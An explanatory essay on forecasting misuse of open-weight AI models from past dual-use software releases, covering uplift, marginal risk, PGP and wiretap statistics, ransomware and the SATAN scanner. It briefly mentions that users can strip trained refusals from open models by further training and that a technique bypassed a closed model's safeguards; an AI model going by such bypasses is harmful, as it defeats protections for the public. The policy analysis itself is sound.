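# What past releases of dual-use software reveal about forecasting misuse of open AI models

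## How past releases can be used to forecast misuse

Dual-use software has functions that serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A program that scans a network for weak points, for example, produces the same list for an administrator who wants to fix them and an intruder who wants to exploit them. Programmers have released such tools to the public for decades, often despite objections that criminals would use them too. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models and the governments that oversee them now face the same objection. A developer has to judge how people will misuse a capable model before releasing it, because nobody can recall the model once others have copies.

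The release of an open-weight model is final because anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numerical parameters set in training that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access only through its own service, so it can watch what they ask for and cut them off. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all of them Chinese, among the capable open-weight models. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

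*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) traces both the benefits and the risks of open models to five properties. More people can access them, users can customise them more deeply, and they run on local hardware, so a hospital can use one without sending patient records elsewhere. The developer also cannot rescind access and, by default, does not see what users do. Filters and account bans that run on the developer's servers no longer apply when someone runs the model elsewhere. Refusals trained into the model remain, but a user can remove them with further training.

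Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this is a significant barrier to casual misusers. Motivated misusers can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot push a fix to everyone who has the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that release has no "undo" function and that malicious users have good reason to refuse a safer update.

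A closed developer can withdraw a model after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice reposted by Willison (2026). If the weights of Fable 5 had been on thousands of private computers, Anthropic could not have switched off those copies.

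With open weights, nearly everything depends on judgement before release. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but these tests have limits. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that they can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang adds that Anthropic, after extensive testing of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, could not confidently rule out that it might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to consider releasing in stages, first to vetted partners, though the last stage is still irreversible. Tests for dangerous abilities also measure only what a model can do, so they don't show what people will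 choose to do with it. Earlier releases of dual-use software are probably the best evidence of that available in advance.

### Forecasting from a reference class

Reference class forecasting is a method for using that sort of history. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in the 1970s, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a routine for estimating the cost of roads and railways. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a starting estimate. The procedure, as Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets it out, has three steps:

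1. Choose the class. It has to be broad enough for its statistics to mean something and narrow enough for its members to be comparable with the new case.
2. Find out how the class turned out. For a cost or a duration this is a distribution of results. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurred.
3. Place the new case within those results, adjusting for whatever makes it different.

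Flyvbjerg retells a story of Kahneman's that includes all three steps. Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He said about 40 percent had given up, and he could recall none that finished in under seven years or took more than ten. He thought this team was slightly below average compared with those teams. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

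The earlier teams are the reference class here, 40 percent is the base rate of failure, and "slightly below average" is the adjustment. The expert had known about those teams all along, but until somebody asked, he had reasoned only from the details of the current project, a habit Flyvbjerg calls the inside view.

Flyvbjerg describes the statistical operation as pulling the forecaster's best guess toward the average of the class. If *m* is the class average, *g* is the forecaster's guess, and *r* is a number between 0 and 1 for how well such guesses have tracked past outcomes, the corrected forecast is *m* + *r*(*g* − *m*). This equals the class average when *r* = 0 and the forecaster's guess when *r* = 1. For example, if the curriculum teams that finished took 8.5 years on average, the guess is 2 years, and *r* is 0.2, the forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years. The 0.2 is illustrative,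 but any low value gives a forecast far closer to the actual time than 2 years.

Most of the arguing is over the adjustment, and Flyvbjerg's rule for it is strict. Managers may budget for smaller overruns than the class suffered only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. The equivalent rule for software would be that anyone who expects a new AI model to do more or less harm than earlier tools must name the difference and give evidence that it matters. Seger and colleagues accept that open release has brought net benefits for most software so far, but they expect highly capable models to be an exception, partly because flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in an ordinary program.

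Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and that a good reference class is hard to find for unfamiliar technology. Both problems apply to open AI models. His cost estimates for roads rested on 172 completed projects. Well-documented releases of dual-use software are far fewer, and people disagree about which of them resemble an AI model. Even a fair sample would give an imprecise estimate if it were small. If the feared harm followed 3 releases out of 10, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7 percent to about 65 percent.

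### Uplift and marginal risk

A base rate measures how often harm followed a release. The release did not necessarily cause the harm, because the culprits may have had other ways to cause it.

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of succeeding at a task, compared with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the tool with people who have some baseline, such as internet access without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform with AI and H is how well they perform alone. A value of 1 means the AI made no difference.

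A tool that raises someone's chance of success from 1 to 5 percent has the same uplift ratio as one that raises it from 10 to 50 percent, but the second produces ten times as many additional successes. For a person who could never have done the task alone, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, however small the chance with AI. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute means gains by bad actors attempting harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, compares one version of a model with another, without human participants. Two reports of "low uplift" may therefore describe quite different measurements.

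Marginal risk is the risk to society that a release adds beyond what existing tools, information and closed models already allow. It depends on uplift, which is how much the release helps one person do one task, but also on how many people want to do the task and how well others can defend against them. A small uplift for a million fraudsters can therefore add more risk than a large uplift on a task hardly anyone wants to do.

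A forecast of misuse depends on the baseline, meaning what people could already do without the release. When the US government acted against Fable 5 because of a technique for bypassing its safeguards, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) in effect made a marginal-risk argument. It said that the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone do what a system's owner did not permit), and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Developers of open-weight models can make the same argument about each release.

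Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound across successive releases even when each looks acceptable on its own. If ten releases each raise some risk by 5 percent, together they raise it by 63 percent, but a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will see an increase of just 5 percent each time.

### The Kapoor and Bommasani framework

Kapoor and colleagues turned marginal risk into a six-point procedure, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst has to:

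1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law;
4. give evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences;
5. work out how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps with the same models;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

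Kapoor and colleagues then used their framework to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, one each on spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. They found six of the seven incomplete, including the one by Seger and colleagues. They cautioned that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. Their finding was only that these studies did not, on their own, establish that open models had increased the risk to society, and it is not evidence that open models had not increased it.

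Kapoor and colleagues tried their own method on two cases and reached different conclusions. For software that finds vulnerabilities automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models low. Attackers already had such tools, including Metasploit, a free framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. For digitally altered sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but using it took skill. Once someone has adapted an open model to a particular victim, people without skill can use it, and many image models run on a phone or a laptop. Victims had already been documented, and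 no defence looked likely to work well.

Both verdicts are based on the evidence available in February 2024. The low one depended on assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated, chiefly that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The second assumption looks weaker now. Kahn recalls that when Anthropic first presented Mythos, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly, and open models are only months behind closed ones. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

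As its designers acknowledge, the framework also offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover "unknown unknowns", harms that nobody has thought of. Past releases can help a little with unknown unknowns by showing how often people were surprised.

### Five things to record about a release

A past release counts as evidence about AI only if the record shows what people said they feared at the time, whether it happened and how long that took, how much harm resulted, what the release added to the means people already had, and any misuse that nobody had forecast.

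Evidence of what people feared about a release has to come from documents written at the time, because people who know how a release turned out tend to remember having expected it. The lag between a tool's release and its misuse can be measured to the first documented case or to misuse at scale, and the choice matters. A fear that has not come true after two years may come true in the fifth, so a recent release that has caused no visible trouble is weaker evidence of safety than an older release that has also caused none.

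Scale distinguishes a single arrest from widespread criminal activity, and can be measured in victims, incidents or money. Most misuse goes unreported, so any total is probably an underestimate. The fourth entry, marginal risk seen in hindsight, is usually the hardest to fill in. Investigators may find a public tool on an intruder's computer, but they can seldom establish whether the intruder would otherwise have bought another tool, written one, or given up. The last entry covers harms that no one predicted, so that forecasters are not graded only on the questions they thought to ask. A tool could do serious damage in a way that no one had mentioned, even if every stated fear about it proved groundless.

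A forecast will go badly wrong if it confuses misuse of any kind with the specific harm that critics feared. Suppose critics predict that a lock-picking manual will cause a wave of burglaries, and a year later the police arrest one burglar carrying a copy. Somebody has misused the manual, but the predicted wave has not come. Software that millions of people use will nearly always find a criminal user eventually, so the base rate for misuse of any kind will be close to 100 percent for any such tool. If criminals misused nine releases out of ten and the feared harm followed two of them, the base rate would be 90 percent for misuse and 20 percent for the feared harm. A developer deciding whether to prepare for abuse at all needs the first figure, and one estimating the chance of a particular catastrophe should start from the second.

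## Strong encryption: PGP and the fear of criminals going dark

In the 1990s, US officials who wanted to limit strong encryption put their predictions of harm in writing, some with numbers. Since 2000, the US courts have recorded some of the outcomes, so anyone can check those predictions against official figures.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it works as well for a drug trafficker as for a bank. Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote an encryption program named Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. In June 1991 it appeared on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, where anyone could copy it for free.

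### What PGP gives its users

Older ciphers use the same key to lock and unlock a message, so two people have to share a key secretly before they can exchange secret messages. Public-key encryption uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, one that the user publishes and one that the user keeps private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. Strangers can correspond secretly this way, and no phone company or email provider holds a key that it could give to the police. A user can also sign a message with the private key, which lets readers check who wrote it.

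Public-key encryption is slow, so PGP encrypts the message with a fresh random key under a conventional cipher, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Each extra bit in the random key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper would have to search. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) recounts that in July 1998 a team used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. PGP's keys were 128 bits long, which gives 2⁷² (nearly 5 billion trillion) times as many possibilities, too many for any government to search. Police who want to read a PGP message have to find the key or the unencrypted text some other way.

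### The export case and the Clipper chip

The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a felony. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 (Weise, *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*, 1996), and the maximum sentence was 51 months (Arthur, *The Independent*). Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the Internet himself. His lawyer told reporters that he had given it to friends as a political statement about privacy (*Zimmermann case dropped*, The Irish Times). The prosecutors closed the case on 11 January 1996 and declined to explain why (*Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, IEEE, 1996).

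By then people all over the world had the program. The export rules did not cover printed books, so when version 5.0 came out, dozens of volunteers scanned its source code from a printed copy and put the result on a server in Norway.

Meanwhile, the government was trying to give the public strong encryption without losing its wiretaps. In 1992, AT&T had announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials feared that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a substitute, which AT&T agreed to use. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) is an inside account by Matt Blaze, who was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories.

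The substitute was the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which was encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a wiretap order could read the serial number, get the two halves from the agencies, combine them into the permanent key and decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a block with a valid checksum, a short number computed from the rest of the data.

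Blaze found in 1994 that this checksum was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 tries on average, and then talk under the government's own strong cipher while police received a block that unlocked nothing. His finding made the front page of the *New York Times*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology replied in June 1994 that the government had met its basic objective and that key escrow was "still the only such technology available". NIST (1994) argued that most Americans had almost no telephone privacy without it. Denning, who had reviewed Clipper for the government, also thought the system would survive the flaw.

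Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his paper on Clipper. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies, and criminals had little reason to buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. Clipper also needed a special chip, although software could already do the same job for almost nothing. Officials revived the idea as "key recovery", and from December 1996 they let companies export products of any key length if the products had a recovery feature. By the end of the decade they had given up on that too and relaxed the export rules for mass-market products. Opponents of controls on open AI models now cite this retreat.

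### The forecast

Federal agents had been tapping telephones since they chased bootleggers in the 1920s, and Congress formally authorised the practice for serious crimes in 1968, according to the think tank ITIF (2020). Police valued wiretaps because recordings of suspects' own words are hard to dispute in court. FBI director Louis Freeh told senators in July 1997 that a wiretap had also let agents break up a plot to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels while the plotters were mixing the explosives.

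Freeh (1997), in *Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, forecast that widespread encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime". He accepted that businesses needed strong encryption and that some criminals would always avoid products with key recovery, but his concern was what most people would use by default. He argued that companies would demand key recovery for their stored files, since they might lose the keys, but that the market would never supply it for calls and emails in transit because no customer needed it there. Denning had written in 1994 that without key escrow the Internet could become a "safe haven for criminal and terrorist activity".

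Freeh's numbers were small but rising. Encryption had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, its computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 percent of all its computer cases. Passwords probably account for much of that, since Denning and Baugh later found that they came up five times as often as encryption in FBI computer examinations.

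Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and William Baugh, a former assistant director of the FBI, tried to measure how often investigators encountered encryption. They sent a questionnaire to investigators' mailing lists and interviewed police. The FBI's computer forensics team estimated for them that it had encountered encryption in 5 to 6 percent of its 2,000 cases in 1996. In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) applied the 5 percent to an estimate of all such cases elsewhere, which gave 250 to 500 encryption cases in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. They estimated that the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year.

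Starting from 500 cases, growth of 50 percent a year would produce about 29,000 cases after ten years, while growth of 100 percent a year would produce 512,000. Denning and Baugh did not project ten years ahead, but anyone making policy for the following decade had to.

Denning and Baugh's account of these cases was less alarming than Freeh's. Encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about, because police had got the key by consent, found it on a disk, guessed the password, or used other evidence. Japanese police found the key to the files of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that gassed the Tokyo subway, on a floppy disk. A few investigations did fail, including two into stolen intellectual property and one into counterfeiting, and breaking a code could take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Denning and Baugh also forecast that the damage would depend on what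 companies built into their main products, because many criminals would use whatever came with the machine rather than install something extra.

### What the wiretap counts show

In 1998 the FBI's forensics team began recording encryption systematically, and by December it had found encryption in 12 of 299 examinations, or 4 percent. Denning and Baugh suggested that the earlier estimate might have been too high, or that ordinary criminals without the skill to encrypt were buying computers too. With 299 examinations, the true share could have been anywhere from about 2 to 7 percent, so the new figure neither confirmed nor refuted the earlier estimate.

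Wiretaps have a longer record, since the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has had to tell Congress each year since 2000 how many taps encountered encryption and in how many it kept police from reading the plain text. The counts cover taps that judges approve in criminal cases and exclude foreign-intelligence surveillance. In 2000, agents encountered encryption in 22 taps and could read all of them. If Freeh's 12 frustrated intercepts had merely doubled each year, there would have been 192 by then. In 2001, agents encountered encryption in 16 taps and again could read all of them. Blaze, writing in 2011, cited the latest count, 6 taps with encryption out of 3,194, and concluded that law enforcement's worst fears had not come true.

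The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2012 Wiretap Report* (2013) was the office's first to include wiretaps that encryption had made unreadable. It listed four, in a year when judges approved 3,395 wiretaps. The number was still tiny in 2015, and opponents of government access took it as proof that the alarm was false. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued this in *Wiretaps Increase Sharply in 2015, No Evidence of Government Surveillance "Going Dark"* (2016), as did The Intercept in *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016).

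Their timing was unlucky, because state police encountered encryption in 57 wiretaps in 2016, up from 7 the year before, and could not read 48 of them, according to the office's 2016 figures. In 2019, state police encountered it in 343 wiretaps and could not read 334, according to that year's figures. The figures below combine state and federal wiretaps.

| Year | Taps approved | Met encryption | Could not be read | Unreadable share of all taps |
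|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | up to 4 | about 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | at least 4 | at least 0.1% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The 2020 row adds up the state and federal numbers from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' 2020 release, and the last row adds up those from its *Wiretap Report 2025*. Prosecutors reported no data on 329 of the 2025 taps, so the unreadable share among taps with data is closer to 35 percent.

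In April 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, for more than a billion users. The number of unreadable wiretaps began to jump that same year. The courts' figures don't list the apps involved, so the link to WhatsApp is an inference, but it closely fits Denning and Baugh's conditional forecast. Criminals had been able to install PGP for 25 years, yet encryption had interfered with hardly any wiretaps. The problem seems to have grown only when encryption was added to an app that people already used.

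### Why the counts understate the effect

FBI spokesman Christopher Allen said in 2016 that the low counts were unsurprising because agents "now recognize when they are likely to encounter encryption" and do not waste time on taps that would fail (The Washington Times, 2016). The courts can count only the taps that are requested, so the ones agents decide against do not appear in the totals.

Suppose detectives want to tap 2,000 suspects and know that 500 of them talk only through an encrypted app. They seek taps on the other 1,500, and 15 of those suspects turn out to use encryption too. The courts will report encryption in 1 percent of taps, though it would have defeated 26 percent of the taps the detectives wanted. The number of taps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, as one would expect if agents had stopped seeking taps on suspects who use encryption. But the fall could have other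 causes. For the latest year, the courts' office mentions a government shutdown, changed priorities, and a backlog of cases that the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared the year before.

The counts are also rough. According to a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, every county prosecutor might have "a unique interpretation" of what to report. A tap that encounters encryption may also still be useful, for example because the suspect makes unencrypted calls too. Police arrested 5,633 people as a result of wiretaps in 2025, 3 percent more than in 2024, even though there were about a quarter fewer taps.

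The FBI could have settled much of this with better records, which Denning and Baugh had asked for in 1997. In 2015 a senior FBI official, Amy Hess, admitted that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data" (The Intercept, *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*). The bureau then relied heavily on a count of locked phones its technicians could not open, which it admitted in 2018 was too high. Encryption had caused real trouble by then, but these failures made the FBI's evidence hard to believe.

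### EncroChat and the other ways in

Counts of unreadable wiretaps do not show how many criminals escaped. *Going dark?* (Hartel and van Wegberg, 2021) examined a sample of 1,345 from 6,619 relevant Dutch criminal judgments from 2015 to 2020. It compared cases in which defendants had used special PGP phones, cases in which they had used WhatsApp, and cases with neither, in which the police had used technical powers such as phone taps. Excluding procedural rulings, courts convicted 93.4 percent of the PGP users, 94.8 percent of the WhatsApp users and 91.9 percent of the rest. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

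The police did have to work harder for the PGP convictions, using technical powers in 80 percent of the PGP cases against 60 percent of the WhatsApp cases. Like the wiretap counts, the study misses most cases in which encryption left the police with too little evidence, because these normally never reach a court. Hartel and van Wegberg acknowledge this gap and asked the Netherlands Forensic Institute for figures on abandoned cases, but none were public. So the study is good evidence that encryption does not help defendants at trial, but it can't show how many suspects avoided trial because of it.

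The PGP phones in those cases came from companies that sold stripped-down handsets at high prices, mostly to criminals. EncroChat was one of the largest. French police started investigating it in 2017 after they kept finding its phones in operations against organised crime, according to OCCRP's *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023). So for several years, serious criminals did have the private channel that Freeh had feared. In 2020 the police broke into the service through its servers. Hartel and van Wegberg write that the administrators had made mistakes with those servers.

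Investigators obtained 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000 EncroChat users, more than a wiretap could have given them, according to Riehle's *Results of EncroChat Take-Down*. Three years later Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, counted 6,558 arrests, 7,134 years of prison sentences, nearly €740 million in seized cash and 103.5 tonnes of cocaine. The cases are still going through the courts. In October 2026 a Belfast judge sentenced a man over drugs and cash that police had found in 2020, according to 4ni's *Dunmurry Man Jailed For EncroChat-Linked Drugs Offences* (2026).

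Police can read EncroChat as evidence for or against the forecast that encryption would let criminals go dark. Criminals did adopt strong encryption on a large scale and planned drug shipments with it. But the police had other ways to get the messages, and criminals who all bought the same phone had put their secrets on one company's servers. Someone who runs PGP on an ordinary laptop doesn't depend on such a company, so the police need that person's own device or password.

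### Ransomware, which officials did not forecast

Freeh and Denning worried mainly that criminals would use encryption to hide their own secrets. Other criminals have used it to lock victims' files and demand money for the key, a practice called ransomware that is now an industry.

Adam Young of Columbia University and Moti Yung of IBM described ransomware in 1996, the year before Freeh's testimony. An earlier program, the AIDS Information Trojan, had already scrambled victims' file names and demanded payment, but it failed because the unlocking key was inside the program, where an analyst could find it. Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, pointed out that public-key encryption removes this weakness. The attacker's program needs to contain only the public key, so someone who takes it apart still can't undo the damage. They expected attackers to demand electronic money, and they recommended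 regular backups.

Few people listened. Years later, in *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware*, Young and Yung recalled audiences who insisted that no victim would ever pay. By then, criminals were collecting an estimated $1 billion a year, and in May 2017 the WannaCry program had locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. A Los Angeles hospital had paid $17,000 to get its systems back. Some criminals worked from kits that others had published as source code.

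Payments remain near that level. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the research company Chainalysis traced $892 million in payments for 2024 and about $820 million so far for 2025, a total likely to rise as more payments come to light. Only 28 percent of victims paid in 2025, a record low, while the number of claimed attacks rose by half. The payment totals don't include what victims lost while their systems were down.

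Officials had partly foreseen this kind of extortion. In 1994 Denning listed employees who "hold information for ransom" among the possible abusers of encryption, in another passage from the Elon University collection, and Freeh mentioned extortion by a "rogue employee" as a reason for companies to want key recovery. In 1999 Denning and Baugh knew of a few such attempts by insiders, all unsuccessful, and warned separately that anonymous digital cash could help extortionists. Officials expected the extortionist to be an employee, and nobody in the policy debate seems to have pictured strangers doing it to thousands of organisations at once.

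Key recovery would not have prevented ransomware, because ransomware developers write their own programs and would have been very unlikely to give a government agency a copy of their keys.

### The benefits, and the argument since

Banks, shops and Internet users have depended on strong encryption ever since the export rules loosened. PGP itself helped human-rights groups and journalists in hostile countries. Hartel and van Wegberg write, based on letters from human-rights groups, that it probably saved hundreds of lives during the conflict in Kosovo. In 2024, after the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into US telephone companies, US agencies themselves advised people to use end-to-end encryption. It limits what an intruder in a phone company's network can read, because the company itself can read very little.

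This is also the core of the cryptographers' case against lawful access, meaning a way for police with a court order to read encrypted messages. They argue that any such access is a weakness, and that nobody can guarantee only the police will use it. Blaze adds that encryption mostly stops mass eavesdropping. Investigators can still target the phone or computer where a suspect's messages exist in readable form, which he considers more accountable than tapping a network.

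The police can fairly reply that going after devices one by one is slow and expensive. According to Hartel and van Wegberg, the FBI paid more than $1 million to open the iPhone of the gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino attack. Breaking into a server helped against EncroChat, but a court is unlikely to let police do the same to a service with a billion law-abiding users. *Identifying interception possibilities for WhatsApp communication* (2020) describes several remaining methods and concludes that they only partly restore what the police had lost.

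Better records of past investigations could show how far police can replace wiretaps, but not whether police can be given secure access to encrypted communications, which depends on how the system is designed. Clipper doesn't settle that question either, because it was a single design that its makers drew up in a hurry. Still, no government has yet persuaded cryptographers that it has a safe design.

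Governments have kept trying to limit strong encryption. Britain can issue a "technical capability notice" ordering a company to weaken or switch off encryption. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) recounts that when Britain issued one to Apple, the company stopped offering British customers Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts cloud backups end to end, rather than build a way in. The paper also discusses a proposal to make messaging apps scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them.

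Police hacking has also raised legal problems. French police obtained the messages of Sky ECC, another encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and shared them with other countries. In December 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court concluded that defendants on trial in the Netherlands, Germany or Italy must in principle be able to contest the operation before a French court, according to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026).

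### The record for encryption

1. What people feared: officials forecast that criminals and terrorists would communicate beyond the reach of the police, and that this would devastate law enforcement.
2. Whether it happened, and when: criminals were using PGP by 1994, within about three years of its release. The first unreadable wiretaps appeared in the US courts' figures for 2012, after 21 years, and they passed a hundred a year only in the late 2010s. The predicted devastation has not followed.
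3. Scale: police could not read 486 US wiretaps in 2025, or 28 percent of the total, and EncroChat alone had about 60,000 users. Nobody knows how many investigations the police have abandoned.
4. What the release added: PGP itself probably added little. The mathematics was already public, criminals could buy other encryption products, and the wiretaps went dark after a popular app encrypted everyone's messages by default. Strong encryption as a whole added much more.
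5. Misuse that the forecasters missed: ransomware, which took in about $0.9 billion in 2024. Two researchers described it in 1996, but the officials' forecasts mentioned only extortion by insiders.

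## SATAN, Metasploit and the publication of exploits

Encryption hides much of the evidence of its own misuse, which makes the wiretap counts hard to interpret, but attacks on computers leave more traces. Security companies now log attempted break-ins on huge numbers of machines, so researchers can see which of tens of thousands of vulnerabilities attackers have tried to exploit. In 1995, when a free tool for finding vulnerabilities first caused a public row, the best record was a count of the incidents that victims chose to report.

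### SATAN

Dan Farmer, an American security researcher, and Wietse Venema, a Dutch computer scientist, released the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, on 5 April 1995. Fisher's *A Look at SATAN* explained it in a newsletter from CIAC, a US government team that responded to computer incidents. SATAN scanned a chosen part of the Internet, examined the network services, such as file sharing, on each machine that answered, and listed the weaknesses it found. Anyone could run it against a network on another continent.

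According to Garfinkel's *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (1996), security experts "both hailed and reviled" SATAN when it came out. Critics worried that it was so automated and easy to use that people with only rudimentary skills could break into systems with it. Garfinkel was writing 20 months after the release, but the people who handled break-ins had taken it seriously at the time. The CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that had collected reports of Internet break-ins since 1988, examined a pre-release version and published an advisory on what it could detect. CIAC devoted a special issue of the newsletter to it. On 21 April, the CERT Coordination Center's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) warned that a flaw connected with SATAN itself could disclose a password.

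CERT's counts of reported incidents show no wave of break-ins in 1995, the year SATAN was released. Reports had risen by 75 percent in 1994, from 1,334 to 2,341. In 1995 they rose by 3 percent, to 2,412, the smallest annual increase since the team opened.

The slowdown in reports to the CERT Coordination Center doesn't prove that break-ins had levelled off. CERT gave several reasons for it, none of them to do with SATAN. Newer response teams were taking some of the reports, sites had learned to handle repeat incidents without telling anyone, and CERT's staff had become better at recognising when separate reports belonged to one large incident. CERT also warned that its totals did not reflect how sophisticated intruders' toolkits had become, or how readily experts shared their knowledge with novices. Unskilled intruders could therefore already get help elsewhere, which would have limited what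 SATAN added.

Other records from the time are consistent with this. In November 1995, seven months after SATAN's release, the CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:03* (1995) grouped most reported incidents into four categories and listed packet sniffers first. Packet sniffers record network traffic, including passwords, which SATAN did not do. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, examined 4,299 incidents in CERT's files and found that they were generally becoming rarer relative to the size of the Internet, except for denial-of-service attacks, which try to knock a machine offline. He estimated that a typical machine was involved in an incident about once in 45 years.

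None of this rules out misuse, since victims who discover a break-in seldom learn which scanner, if any, was used to find their machine. But a large wave of break-ins caused by SATAN would have been hard to miss. Howard estimated the chance that a severe incident went unreported to CERT at 4 percent or less.

### Farmer's survey

Late in 1996, Farmer used SATAN to scan about 2,200 computers for weaknesses without asking their owners' permission, though he broke into none of them. His *Footnotes* give the split as about 1,700 prominent sites, including those of banks, newspapers and federal institutions, and 500 randomly chosen sites for comparison. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) reported that nearly two-thirds of the prominent machines had serious potential vulnerabilities, about twice the rate among the randomly chosen ones. Garfinkel reported that 31 percent were highly vulnerable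 and another 34 percent somewhat vulnerable.

Farmer wrote in his notes on *Testing methodology* that he did not know enough statistics to do a proper statistical survey. Venema thought the survey's results were probably too low, because SATAN recognised only widely known problems. There was no earlier survey of the same sites, so nobody can tell whether they had become safer since SATAN came out.

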